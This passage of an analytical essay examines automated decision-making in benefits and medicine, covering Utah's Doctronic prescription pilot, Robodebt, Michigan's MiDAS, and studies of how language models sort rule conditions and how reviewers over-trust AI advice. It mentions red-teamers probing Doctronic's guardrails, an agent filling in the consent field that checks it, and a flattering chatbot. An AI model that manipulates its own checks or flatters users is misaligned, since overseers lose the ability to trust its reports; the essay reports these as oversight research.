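A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two physicians approved. This figure favors the system because the second review, which took place only after a disagreement, could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The reviewers also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had failed to ask about.

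All of these results come from Doctronic's own physicians. The company's stronger claims have even less independent support. Before the launch, it told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but it had reviewed those cases itself, and they involved a different task from renewing prescriptions. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz called the AI "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but nothing published from the pilot comes close to showing that.

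After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is mildly reassuring, but physicians were authorising every prescription, so it shows little about what the AI would do alone. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the system's guardrails substantially limited the risk to typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

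The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is the right comparison, but the slides give no figures for it. They also report that the state had started an independent evaluation and that one drug was no longer on the list.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the pilot's immediate suspension in an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, complaining that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, a reason that will no longer apply once the second phase begins.

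The state's letter requires "consistent safety" before that happens but gives no numerical pass mark. For another Utah pilot, with the company Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement with physicians over the first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000. If both pilots count agreement in the same way, Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail the first test. Legion's standard is looser than it sounds, because a system could pass the first test with four disagreements in 250 requests, which is statistically compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

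Doctronic could also change its system between phases. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been too cautious. That might reduce needless referrals, but it could also increase premature renewals, and the 91% would come from a version no longer in use. After such a change, the state should require the company to repeat at least part of the first phase.

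By the third phase, rare errors will be hard to find. If the system makes one dangerous error in a month of 1,000 renewals, a random 10% check has only a one in ten chance of including it. The state could improve the odds by having physicians review every renewal of the riskiest drugs and a random sample of the rest.

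## Cases that fixed rules do not fit

A system can pass every test and still decide a case badly, because the tests compare its answers with the rule, and the rule may not suit the case. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it isn't clear whether a child's electric toy car is one, and no further facts about the toy will settle it.

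Hart called this feature of general words "open texture". He thought it unavoidable, because lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts and don't decide how far their aim extends until an unforeseen case arises. The people who banned vehicles from the park probably wanted it to be quiet and safe. They never weighed that against children's enjoyment of toy cars, so someone has to weigh the two when a child brings one to the park.

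Rules can also give the wrong result when their words are clear. An ambulance is a vehicle, but keeping it away from an injured walker serves no purpose the lawmakers had in mind. A loudspeaker is not a vehicle, so the ban allows it, although it ruins the quiet. Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive in the first situation and under-inclusive in the second. A rule engine programmed with this ban would turn away every ambulance and admit every loudspeaker.

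The alternative is to judge each case as it arises. Louis Kaplow compared the two approaches in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A rule, such as a speed limit, is defined before anyone acts, whereas a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", is largely defined when someone judges what a driver did. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so it tends to be worth writing when the same situation comes up often.

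Let $F$ be the extra cost of writing the rule, $n$ the number of cases, $a$ the cost of deciding a case by the rule and $b$ the cost of judging it individually. If the rule also gets an extra share $m$ of cases wrong, and each error does harm worth $h$, the rule is the better choice when

$$F < n\,(b - a - mh)$$

Suppose a rule costs $200,000 to write and saves $100 per case. Ignoring errors, it breaks even after 2,000 cases. If it wrongly decides an extra 2% of cases at a cost of $4,000 each, the average saving falls to $20 per case and it breaks even after 10,000 cases. At 3%, errors cost an average of $120 per case, so the rule loses $20 per case and never breaks even.

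### Colorado's "unreasonable" pay cut

Afane and colleagues give an example from Colorado unemployment law. A worker quit on May 15, within a week of the employer cutting their hourly pay from $35 to $25. The employer said the cut was permanent and blamed budget constraints. The going rate for the job in the area was $32 to $38.

In Colorado, such a claim requires that the cut was unreasonable and that the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms. Under state guidance, adjudicators should consider the employer's finances, economic conditions, whether the cut targeted one person or everyone in the same class, and whether similar workers accepted it.

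| Question | What the file contains | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How large was the cut? | $10 an hour, or 29% | Arithmetic |
| How does the new rate compare with local pay? | $7 below the bottom of the range | Arithmetic |
| Did the worker object? | Only that the worker quit within a week | Both sides' accounts |
| Did others get the same cut, and did they accept it? | Nothing | Payroll records and the employer's reply |
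| How bad were the employer's finances? | The employer's own statement | Accounts, and some judgement |
| Was the cut unreasonable? | No direct answer | Weighing all of the above |

An adjudicator can use a checklist to find the gaps in the middle rows. But the adjudicator might fill them all and learn that everyone in the class took the same cut, most stayed, and the employer was losing money. Those facts favour the employer, while the size of the cut and the local rate favour the worker. The guidance doesn't set out how to weigh these facts, so two careful adjudicators could disagree about a complete file.

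Code can still settle some cases without answering the difficult question of whether the cut was unreasonable. If the worker agreed to the new terms, the claim fails under this provision either way.

An agency could replace "unreasonable" with a fixed threshold, such as any pay cut above 20%. A second worker might earn $25 an hour plus a $10 supplement for night shifts, then lose the supplement on moving to days. Like the first worker, they would lose 29% of their pay, but under Colorado's guidance, losing a shift supplement is not unreasonable unless the employer had guaranteed it. A programmer could add an exception for this case, but not for every combination of factors. A fixed threshold would also change the legal test, which the agency may have no authority to do.

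### Letting a model weigh the vague term

Afane and colleagues suggest that a language model could handle contextual questions, such as whether a claimant's job search was a "reasonable effort" given local conditions, while a checklist keeps track of missing facts. That seems plausible, and a model could at least set out the considerations on each side for an official. But their published scores don't separate out the cases that depend on a vague term, so SPEC's 89% score doesn't show how well it handles those cases. A proper test would have several adjudicators judge the same complete files, because a single answer key would hide reasonable disagreement.

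A human adjudicator who takes a harsh view of pay cuts affects only their own caseload, but if one model judges every claim, any tendency in its judgments becomes the state's policy without anyone having adopted it.

### Letting a model sort the conditions

A more modest proposal is for the model to decide only which conditions code can check, and to send the rest to a judge, human or otherwise. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tests whether models can do this. Suppose a rule requires a firm to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check the deadline by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. Sending the deadline to a judge wastes a little money, but if the model leaves materiality to code, the code might approve every disclosure that mentions a conflict, without further review.

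Rhodes asked Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to sort 832 such conditions from six sources. With several versions of the instructions, this took about 22,000 model calls. On conditions chosen to be clear, the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

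The table shows how often each model made the dangerous error of assigning a judgement condition to code. The second column of figures comes from the rules of a working credit agent.

| Model | Regulatory text | Credit agent's rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 46% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulatory text and the least cautious on the agent's rules, so an institution can't rely on picking a cautious model. Rhodes thinks the models misjudged the agent's rules because the rules looked mechanical. One rule forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Checking the field looks like a lookup, but the agent fills in the field, so the lookup would only show what the agent entered.

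Clearer instructions made the models agree more often, but the new agreements were often wrong. When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples, the share of AI Act conditions on which the models disagreed fell from 65% to 34%. On the 71 regulatory conditions where they newly agreed, they were right only 58% of the time, compared with 89% where they had agreed without help. Labelling all 71 as checkable by code would have been right 75% of the time. With eight different but equally correct examples, the new agreements were right 76% of the time and covered a partly different set of conditions.

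Rhodes also tried sending a condition to code only if all four models labeled it checkable. On regulatory text, 97% of the conditions this method accepted were checkable, but it found only about a fifth of all the conditions that code could check. On the credit agent's rules, it accepted 41 of 73 conditions and got seven wrong.

Rhodes's own method, COVER, has a model write the check and then tests it. The check must read fields that the agent can't alter, and its result must respond to changes in those fields but not to rewording of the record. COVER accepted 20 of the 73 conditions and got three of those wrong, so its error rate (15%) was barely lower than unanimity's (17%). It also can't detect whether a check covers the whole condition; for one rule with three obligations, the check covered only one.

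The percentages make these results look more certain than they are. Only 24 of the credit agent's conditions required judgement, and 20 of those came from rules the agent's rule set marks for both code and a judge. On the other four, GPT-4o made the dangerous error three times and Opus once. Another language model supplied the reference answers for the regulatory text. When a person sorted 53 whole FINRA rules instead, the models still disagreed with one another, but all four leaned towards caution.

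The named models also include two from 2024, and nobody has published the same test on current frontier models. Rhodes later added a model trained to reason at length. It did worst of all on the credit agent's rules, but it had only 14 billion parameters.

Most agencies can avoid the problem. Rhodes considers agents that meet a stream of rules nobody has sorted beforehand. But officials at an unemployment agency know their statute, so they can label each condition themselves and review the labels when the law changes. Rhodes also concludes that somebody has to settle the boundary in advance.

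### A hard stop that delayed treatment

Fixed rules caused harm in regulated work long before language models. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe a randomised trial that they and their colleagues began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals and published in 2010.

The trial concerned the blood thinner warfarin and the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. For the first group, the ordering software blocked either drug if the patient was already taking the other. For the second, pharmacists followed the usual practice of phoning the prescriber about the risk. The block was only "nearly" a hard stop because a clinician could override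 it by phoning the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

The hospital's ethics board was so sure the alert would work that it first asked whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of 148 equivalent orders in the control group. The effect weakened after three months.

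The board then ended the trial early because four patients in the alert group had necessary treatment delayed or omitted. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Their records showed no infection or clot caused by the delays. But the alerts had involved only 52 patients, so the four made up about one in 13.

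The trial doesn't show whether the alert did more harm than good, since the researchers didn't count the bleeding it prevented. They also counted it as a success when a doctor gave up on prescribing an antibiotic, even if the patient urgently needed it.

Computer alerts in general have a better record. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing, though it notes the four delays in this trial. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom advised using hard stops very sparingly. He gave the example of isotretinoin, a drug that can cause birth defects, prescribed to a pregnant woman.

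### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule to fill in earnings data that the government did not have. Some benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), software spread a person's annual employment income evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the benefits agency inferred under-reporting and invited the person to prove otherwise. If they didn't, it demanded repayment.

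Suppose a woman earned $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no earnings. Her income for the year was $13,000, or $500 a fortnight on average. The software would infer that she had concealed $500 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits.

Averaging income gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. But Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed official data and found that almost no benefit recipients with earnings had a fully stable income, according to the ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*.

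A bounds calculation on the woman's $13,000 shows only that she earned between nothing and $13,000 while on benefits. The tax data might have justified asking her about her earnings, but not raising a debt. Robodebt did ask people first, but it wrongly treated a failure to reply as proof of the averaged figure.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) declared a welfare debt decision invalid if the government relied only on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had earned at a constant rate. The declaration does not rule out averaging where such evidence exists, for example a contract showing a fixed salary throughout the year. Between 2015 and 2019, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

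### Michigan's fraud findings

FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that Michigan's MiDAS system decided both whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether they had committed fraud. Fraud requires an intentional misrepresentation. A claimant's figures may differ from an employer's because one of them made a mistake, so code can't establish fraud just by finding a discrepancy.

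Claimants who sued alleged that MiDAS sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire and automatically found fraud if they didn't answer within ten days, according to a federal appeals court's opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). If so, MiDAS shared Robodebt's worst feature. A state review found that 93% of the computer system's fraud findings were wrong, the Associated Press (2017) reported. At least one person took her own life after being charged $50,000 in penalties, according to Afane and colleagues.

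In autumn 2015 the agency said that employees would start double-checking the findings. A state audit the following spring found that the agency still needed to explain better why it had accused people, because they could hardly point out a mistake without that explanation. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Sander Levin, a congressman from Michigan, wanted the state to re-examine every automated finding on its own initiative. It is reasonable to ask this of any agency that discovers a faulty rule, because the people harmed may not know they have grounds for complaint.

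### Exceptions, overrides and referral

The simplest fix is to add an exception, which works for cases somebody has already noticed, such as the ambulance in the park. But each exception has to be coded and tested, and none covers the cases nobody foresaw. Lawmakers often deal with this by adding an open-ended exception. Australian family-assistance law has one for debts in "special circumstances", which was at issue in the Federal Court of Australia's *Ellis v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2022). A program can include a question about whether anything unusual happened to the claimant, but somebody still has to judge whether it was special enough.

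Another option is to let an official override the result and record a reason. A hard rule can allow this because it only needs to prevent overrides by the model. The override has to be quick, however. The Pennsylvania clinicians could phone the pharmacy at any time, and four patients still had delayed or missed treatment.

If overriding is too easy or too frequent, people stop thinking about it. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that many alerts may lead doctors to override even the important ones. Requiring a response may not help. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, found that such an alert reduced joint prescribing of warfarin and a group of common painkillers no more than an ordinary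 passive alert did.

The recorded reasons are still useful if somebody reads them, because a rule that officials override 30 times for the same reason probably needs an exception. An agency could also make overrides easier in one direction, for example by letting one official set aside a refusal but requiring two to refuse a claim the rule would allow.

A system can instead refer the case to a person before any decision. This is easy when officials have labelled a condition as vague, because every claim that depends on the word "unreasonable" can go to an adjudicator. It is much harder when a rule is clearly worded but produces a bad result. The ambulance, for example, meets every condition of the ban, and nothing in the code's inputs marks it as unusual. Often only the person affected knows what is wrong, so they need a way to explain it before the decision takes effect.

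The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments explain in plain language how the automation works. It also recommended that departments publish the business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. If Robodebt's rules had been public in 2015, an outside expert could have spotted the income averaging before the first demand went out. Review after a decision depends more on the reviewers, who may accept a wrong output.

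Under English administrative law, and in other countries that follow it, an authority with a statutory discretion may adopt a general policy but must be willing to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970), a ministry had a policy of refusing investment grants for any item costing less than £25. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy, provided that the ministry was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

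A designer needs to check whether the statute uses "must" or "may". If an official "may" waive a debt, software that rejects every waiver request could make the agency's decisions unlawful. If a benefit "must" end at a certain age, the official has no discretion, and overriding the rule would break the law.

### The case for keeping rules fixed

Flexibility has drawbacks that are easy to overlook when a rule has just produced a bad result for somebody. If Colorado's test were a pay cut of more than 20%, a worker could calculate before resigning whether the cut would count. Because the test is whether the cut is "unreasonable", the worker finds out only after resigning. A fixed rule also gives two people with the same facts the same result, whereas an override tends to favour those who know it exists and can argue for it.

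A rule engine also resists pressure from employers who want a claim refused and managers who want stricter decisions to cut spending, but pressure can still influence the people who write and approve its rules. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that Robodebt's averaging might not comply with the law, and the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The Royal Commission found that pressure on a lawyer had influenced later, more favourable advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal. It found that another had misled the Ombudsman, who reported in 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. The software applied the averaging to hundreds of thousands of people without anyone having to press for it again.

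AI developers face the same choice when they decide how a model should behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate, but can produce bad results in situations their writers didn't anticipate. The company generally prefers to cultivate judgement, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions. It considers firm rules most useful when errors would have severe consequences, individual judgement may not be reliable enough, or flexibility would invite manipulation.

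Those criteria support a hard rule against refusing benefits on an assumed fact, because the error can leave someone without income and models are poor at judging whether they have enough information. They offer much less support for a fixed definition of "unreasonable". A rule that only sets when the system must wait usually does less damage in an unusual case than one that determines the result, since an official can still decide the case properly afterwards.

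## How the safeguards create false confidence

Suppose a woman who rents a room in a shared flat applies for food assistance. US rules generally treat people as one household if they live together and also buy and prepare their food together. She shops and cooks for herself, so she is a household of one. But when an online form asks how many people are in her household, she answers three because she has two flatmates. When it asks for household income, she adds their pay to her own.

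The language model that reads the form copies both answers correctly and keeps her exact words as evidence. No required fact is missing, so the ask-first rule doesn't trigger a question. If the monthly limit is $2,000 for one person and $3,400 for three (invented figures), her own $1,500 would qualify her, but the three incomes total $6,000, so the code refuses the claim. The letter cites the income limit and the clause behind it.

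The decision is wrong even though every component worked as intended. The error is hard to spot because the file is complete and the sum is correct. If she had answered correctly and the model had misread a supporting letter, the refusal would have looked just as sound.

### Small errors add up

Suppose a decision depends on six yes-or-no facts, and a model extracts each one correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all six are right is

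$$0.98^6 \approx 0.886$$

or about 89%. If the encoded rule also matches the law in only 97% of cases, the chance that the facts and the rule are both right is $0.886 \times 0.97 \approx 0.859$, or about 86%. A vendor could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy per fact for a system that gets something wrong in one file out of seven.

The share of correct decisions can be higher, because many errors don't change the result. Suppose the encoded rule is right and a claimant has to meet all six conditions:

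| Claimant's true position | Chance of a correct decision |
|---|---|
| Meets all six conditions | 88.6% |
| Fails one | 98.2% |
| Fails two | Over 99.9% |

If the model misreads even one condition, it refuses someone who qualifies. To approve someone who fails two conditions, it would have to misread both and get the other four right. If half the claimants meet every condition and half fail exactly one, about 93% of decisions are correct, but 86% of the errors are wrongful refusals. If meeting any one of the six conditions were enough to qualify, most errors would be wrongful approvals.

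Extraction errors also tend to occur together, since a bad scan can spoil several facts at once. If all the errors fell in the same 2% of files, 98% of files would have no errors. If no two errors fell in the same file, only 88% would. Assuming that errors are independent therefore gives a figure close to the worst case, and an agency should measure the accuracy of complete decisions instead of calculating it from separate error rates.

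The LegalBench results show how much depends on the reading step. Simpson and colleagues report that 46 of the rule engine's 49 wrong answers came from the six randomly chosen tasks, which mostly tested reading. On one contract task, 7 of 55 answers were wrong.

### Full checklists

People can easily mistake a complete checklist for a complete set of facts. In the woman's case, every field had an entry, but the form had no question about whether she shared food with her flatmates.

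An assistant that asks questions can also make people less careful about the answer that follows. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or a door lock, with a list of firm requirements. For half the participants, an assistant asked two questions about their preferences before recommending anything. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a requirement. In one scenario, the person needed a lock in place within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that fit their answer but took two weeks to arrive.

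People who had answered questions accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and said they felt less need to double-check. They were also more likely to accept a fault if it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it didn't (43%). A claimant who has just answered two questions about her household may therefore be especially unlikely to notice that the household figure is wrong.

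Some of the extra acceptance was justified. People accepted 61% of sound recommendations without the questions and 76% with them, partly because the questions let the assistant follow their preferences. The gap between acceptance of sound and faulty recommendations hardly changed, at 22 points without questions and 24 with them. So the questions seem to have made people more likely to accept any recommendation, but no worse at telling sound ones from faulty ones. The decisions were hypothetical, and someone who needs the money might read more closely.

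As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues suggest showing people which requirements the system has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. The woman's letter could read, "We counted your flatmates because you listed them, but we did not check whether you share food with them." She would then know what to correct. The researchers did not test this idea, and experiments with more general warnings are discouraging.

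*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 2,610 people saw a chatbot that tends to flatter its users, with either one of three warnings or no warning above the conversation. The two most explicit warnings slightly lowered trust and related ratings, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and had limited effect on people's susceptibility to the chatbot's advice. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated a banner above AI-generated information as no more influential than having no disclaimer. One participant said that a disclaimer increased their confidence because the AI seemed aware of its limitations.

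Labelling only some items can also make the unlabelled ones seem more credible. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which warnings had this effect even after participants had heard how the labelling worked. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reports that labels on AI-generated pictures made people more susceptible to false claims that came with unlabelled ones, although an earlier study of headlines found no such effect.

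These labels marked suspect material, so they are only a loose guide to how people would treat a "verified" label. But a file that flags two doubtful facts could plausibly make the other four look checked. A useful notice would name the unchecked facts, since a general line such as "some information may be inaccurate" probably won't help much.

### Misunderstood questions

A person who misunderstands a question can answer it honestly and still be wrong. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) reports that applicants for food assistance described struggling with ambiguous processes and bureaucratic language. Someone confused by a question may ask for help, but the woman in the shared flat knew what "household" meant in ordinary English and had no reason to look up the legal definition.

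In *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?* (1997), Michael Schober and Frederick Conrad measured this kind of mistake. Interviewers asked questions from official US surveys, and participants answered them based on invented situations, so the researchers knew the right answers. When a situation clearly fitted the question's terms, almost every answer was right. When the fit was unclear, such as when participants had to decide whether a floor lamp counts as household furniture, letting interviewers explain the official definitions raised accuracy by almost 60 percentage points, but the interviews took much longer.

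A form can provide some of the same benefit by asking about the underlying facts and letting code determine the legal category. The woman would have answered correctly if the form had asked, "Do you usually buy and cook food with anyone you live with?"

People may also give an answer when they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to suspend judgement, although the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with access to the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right. A claimant who would have left a date blank might therefore enter a chatbot's guess. Three-valued extraction would then record the date as present, so the ask-first rule would not trigger a question about it.

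Vera Zúñiga reports that in the emergency study, about 2% to 3% of the decisions the bounds algorithm issued were wrong when the simulated clinician answered 5% of questions wrongly. None of these wrong decisions counted as premature, because the algorithm had an answer to every question that mattered.

A system can ask someone to confirm any value that decides the case, but in that study, confirming low-confidence values brought only a small gain that could have been due to chance. The benefit depends on whether the person or the model makes more mistakes. If the model misreads a yes-or-no fact 2% of the time and the person confirming it is wrong 5% of the time, replacing the model's value with the person's answer would make the file less accurate.

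Comparing the two is better. If their errors are independent, both are wrong only 0.1% of the time, and they disagree 6.8% of the time. An official can settle the disagreements from the original documents. But if the system asked the woman to confirm that her household has three people, she would say yes, so the second question has to approach the fact differently, for example by asking who pays for her groceries.

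### Rules that differ from the law

If an engine's answers always match the encoded rule, the code is working, but the rule itself may not match the law. Robodebt's software averaged incomes as its designers intended, and the debts were still unlawful.

Official guidance often departs from the law because its writers have tried to make the law simple. In *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020), the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky studied US government tools such as the Interactive Tax Assistant, which asks taxpayers questions and tells them whether they can claim a credit or deduction. They call guidance "simplexity" when it presents complicated law as simple without changing the law itself. The result can favour the government or the taxpayer. A taxpayer may miss a deduction, or may claim one that the law doesn't allow, and in that case generally can't hold the agency to the tool's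 answer.

Software that encodes such guidance reproduces its simplifications. If a leaflet says "count everyone you live with", a model will probably write code that counts flatmates, and tests written from the same leaflet will pass. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, which reports experiments with US food assistance and Medicaid, found that public chatbots often risked giving incorrect information in a confident tone, and that language models converted policy into code better when the logic was simple. A simplified leaflet would therefore be easier to encode than the law, so a hurried team would have a reason to use the leaflet instead.

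A high quality score for the rules may not show that they are correct either. Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline's scores come from a language model rather than legal experts, and measure consistency with that model's own criteria. Similarly, a "valid" finding from Amazon's checks means only that an answer follows from the encoded policy. The service's 99% soundness figure also includes all the cases in which it approved nothing.

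The most direct test of an encoded rule is to have people who know the law decide a sample of cases from the statute, without seeing the rule. In Simpson and colleagues' immigration pilot, solicitors review every assessment and make the final decision, which is a stronger safeguard than most agencies could afford. But if they start from the engine's reasoning, they may check each condition it lists and still miss an exemption that nobody encoded, because the reasoning won't include it.

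### Traces, explanations and quotations

An audit trail records how a system reached its answer, which helps to locate an error once somebody suspects one, but it doesn't show that the answer is right. The person affected may have little information beyond the notice, which is often the only public justification for a decision about California food assistance, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025).

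Watanabe and colleagues suggest that a model's ability to explain a medical score correctly could lead users, especially non-experts, to overlook its later mistakes. They did not test this on people, but a related experiment supports the concern.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to check facts that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three science news articles. The facts included where a study took place and what it found, and about 30% of them were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a language model's explanation of the answer.

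The paragraphs and the model's explanations both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the facts roughly as well as those with the full article, but people with the explanations missed more errors. The researchers had told the model to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. They also found signs that the full article was safer for complicated answers.

This is fairly good support for showing the original text beside each extracted fact. But a quotation that passes Vera Zúñiga's exact-match check can still mislead. For example, "My sister lives with me" suggests a household of two, even if the next sentence says she moved out in March. The reviewer should see the surrounding paragraph, with the full document one click away. Even then, some people won't look closely. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which experts in knowledge graphs, which store facts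 as a network, could over-trust wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

Explanations can still improve decisions overall. In a preregistered experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. One group saw only the overall recommendation. Another also saw an explanation and the recommendation based on each type of data alone. The second group followed good advice or rejected bad advice in 66.9% of cases, compared with 61.8% in the first.

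But the second group rejected about 36% of the AI's wrong advice, compared with 44% in the first group. The extra information made people follow the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which helped only because the AI was usually right. On these figures, adding the information would do more harm than good if following wrong advice were more than 3.6 times as damaging as rejecting right advice. That could easily be true of a wrongful refusal that a second look would have prevented.

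### What reviewers do with wrong advice

Many institutions rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 125 caseworkers at Los Angeles non-profits who help people apply for food assistance. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers set the share of correct suggestions, which ranged from 53% to 100%.

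The chatbot helped on average. Caseworkers in the control group got 49% of the questions right, and those with a chatbot that was at least 96% accurate got 76%. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points, from a baseline of 38% on the questions where some caseworkers saw one. The drop was largest on the easy questions, which three-quarters of the control group had answered correctly. A wrong suggestion cut that share by about two-thirds, although there were only four such questions.

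The caseworkers also couldn't tell how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they followed a bad chatbot about as often as a good one. They also rejected good advice, and got only 65% of the hard questions right even with a chatbot that was always right. So telling reviewers to be more sceptical could make their decisions worse when the system is usually right.

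This test was probably harder than real work, because the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas an official can read the manual. However, 37% of participants failed an attention check, and Gosciak and colleagues think this may reflect the competing demands of the job.

Medical experts made similar mistakes in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), but less often. They estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The AI therefore did slightly more harm than good to these judgements, although it left most of them unchanged.

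A review of earlier research also suggests that expertise helps. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found over-reliance on automated advice and four that did not. The evidence of over-reliance was much weaker when experts worked on tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had little reason to be careful. Gosciak and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because their participants were professionals, though half the questions were unlike their daily work.

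The design of the review screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort. An agency that requires a written reason for every override, but lets reviewers accept the system's answer with one click, should expect some errors to go uncorrected. It could ask for a short reason in both cases.

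Reviewers could also record their own answer before they see the system's. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which making people think first reduced over-reliance, although people liked these measures less. Recording an answer first takes more time, so an agency might reserve it for refusals and a sample of other cases.

### Auditing the cases that pass

Reviewers usually concentrate on the cases that a system flags as doubtful. This misses errors like the one in the household figure, because the model read the figure with high confidence and the code did not flag it. Checking a random sample of the cases that passed is the only way to find out how often such errors occur.

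Federal and state teams already review a random sample of unemployment rulings made by people every quarter, according to *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). Similar reviews of food assistance find common errors such as unreported income and misapplied deductions, and Gosciak and colleagues based their test questions on these errors.

Suppose auditors decide 400 randomly chosen cases afresh and find that the system got 12 wrong. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7% to 5.2%. If the agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, probably between 1,700 and 5,200 are wrong. The agency should sample refusals and approvals separately, since the error rate among refusals could be much higher than the overall 3%.

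Auditors should also work without seeing the system's answer, because a wrong suggestion could mislead them as it misled the caseworkers. Magesh and colleagues used blind review in a trial with Colorado's labour department. Eight adjudicators drafted follow-up questions for 200 old unemployment claims, some weeks with an AI tool that suggested questions and some weeks without it. All eight rated the tool useful. But quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts were written with it showed no clear preference, and it saved an average of only four seconds per draft, which could be due to chance.

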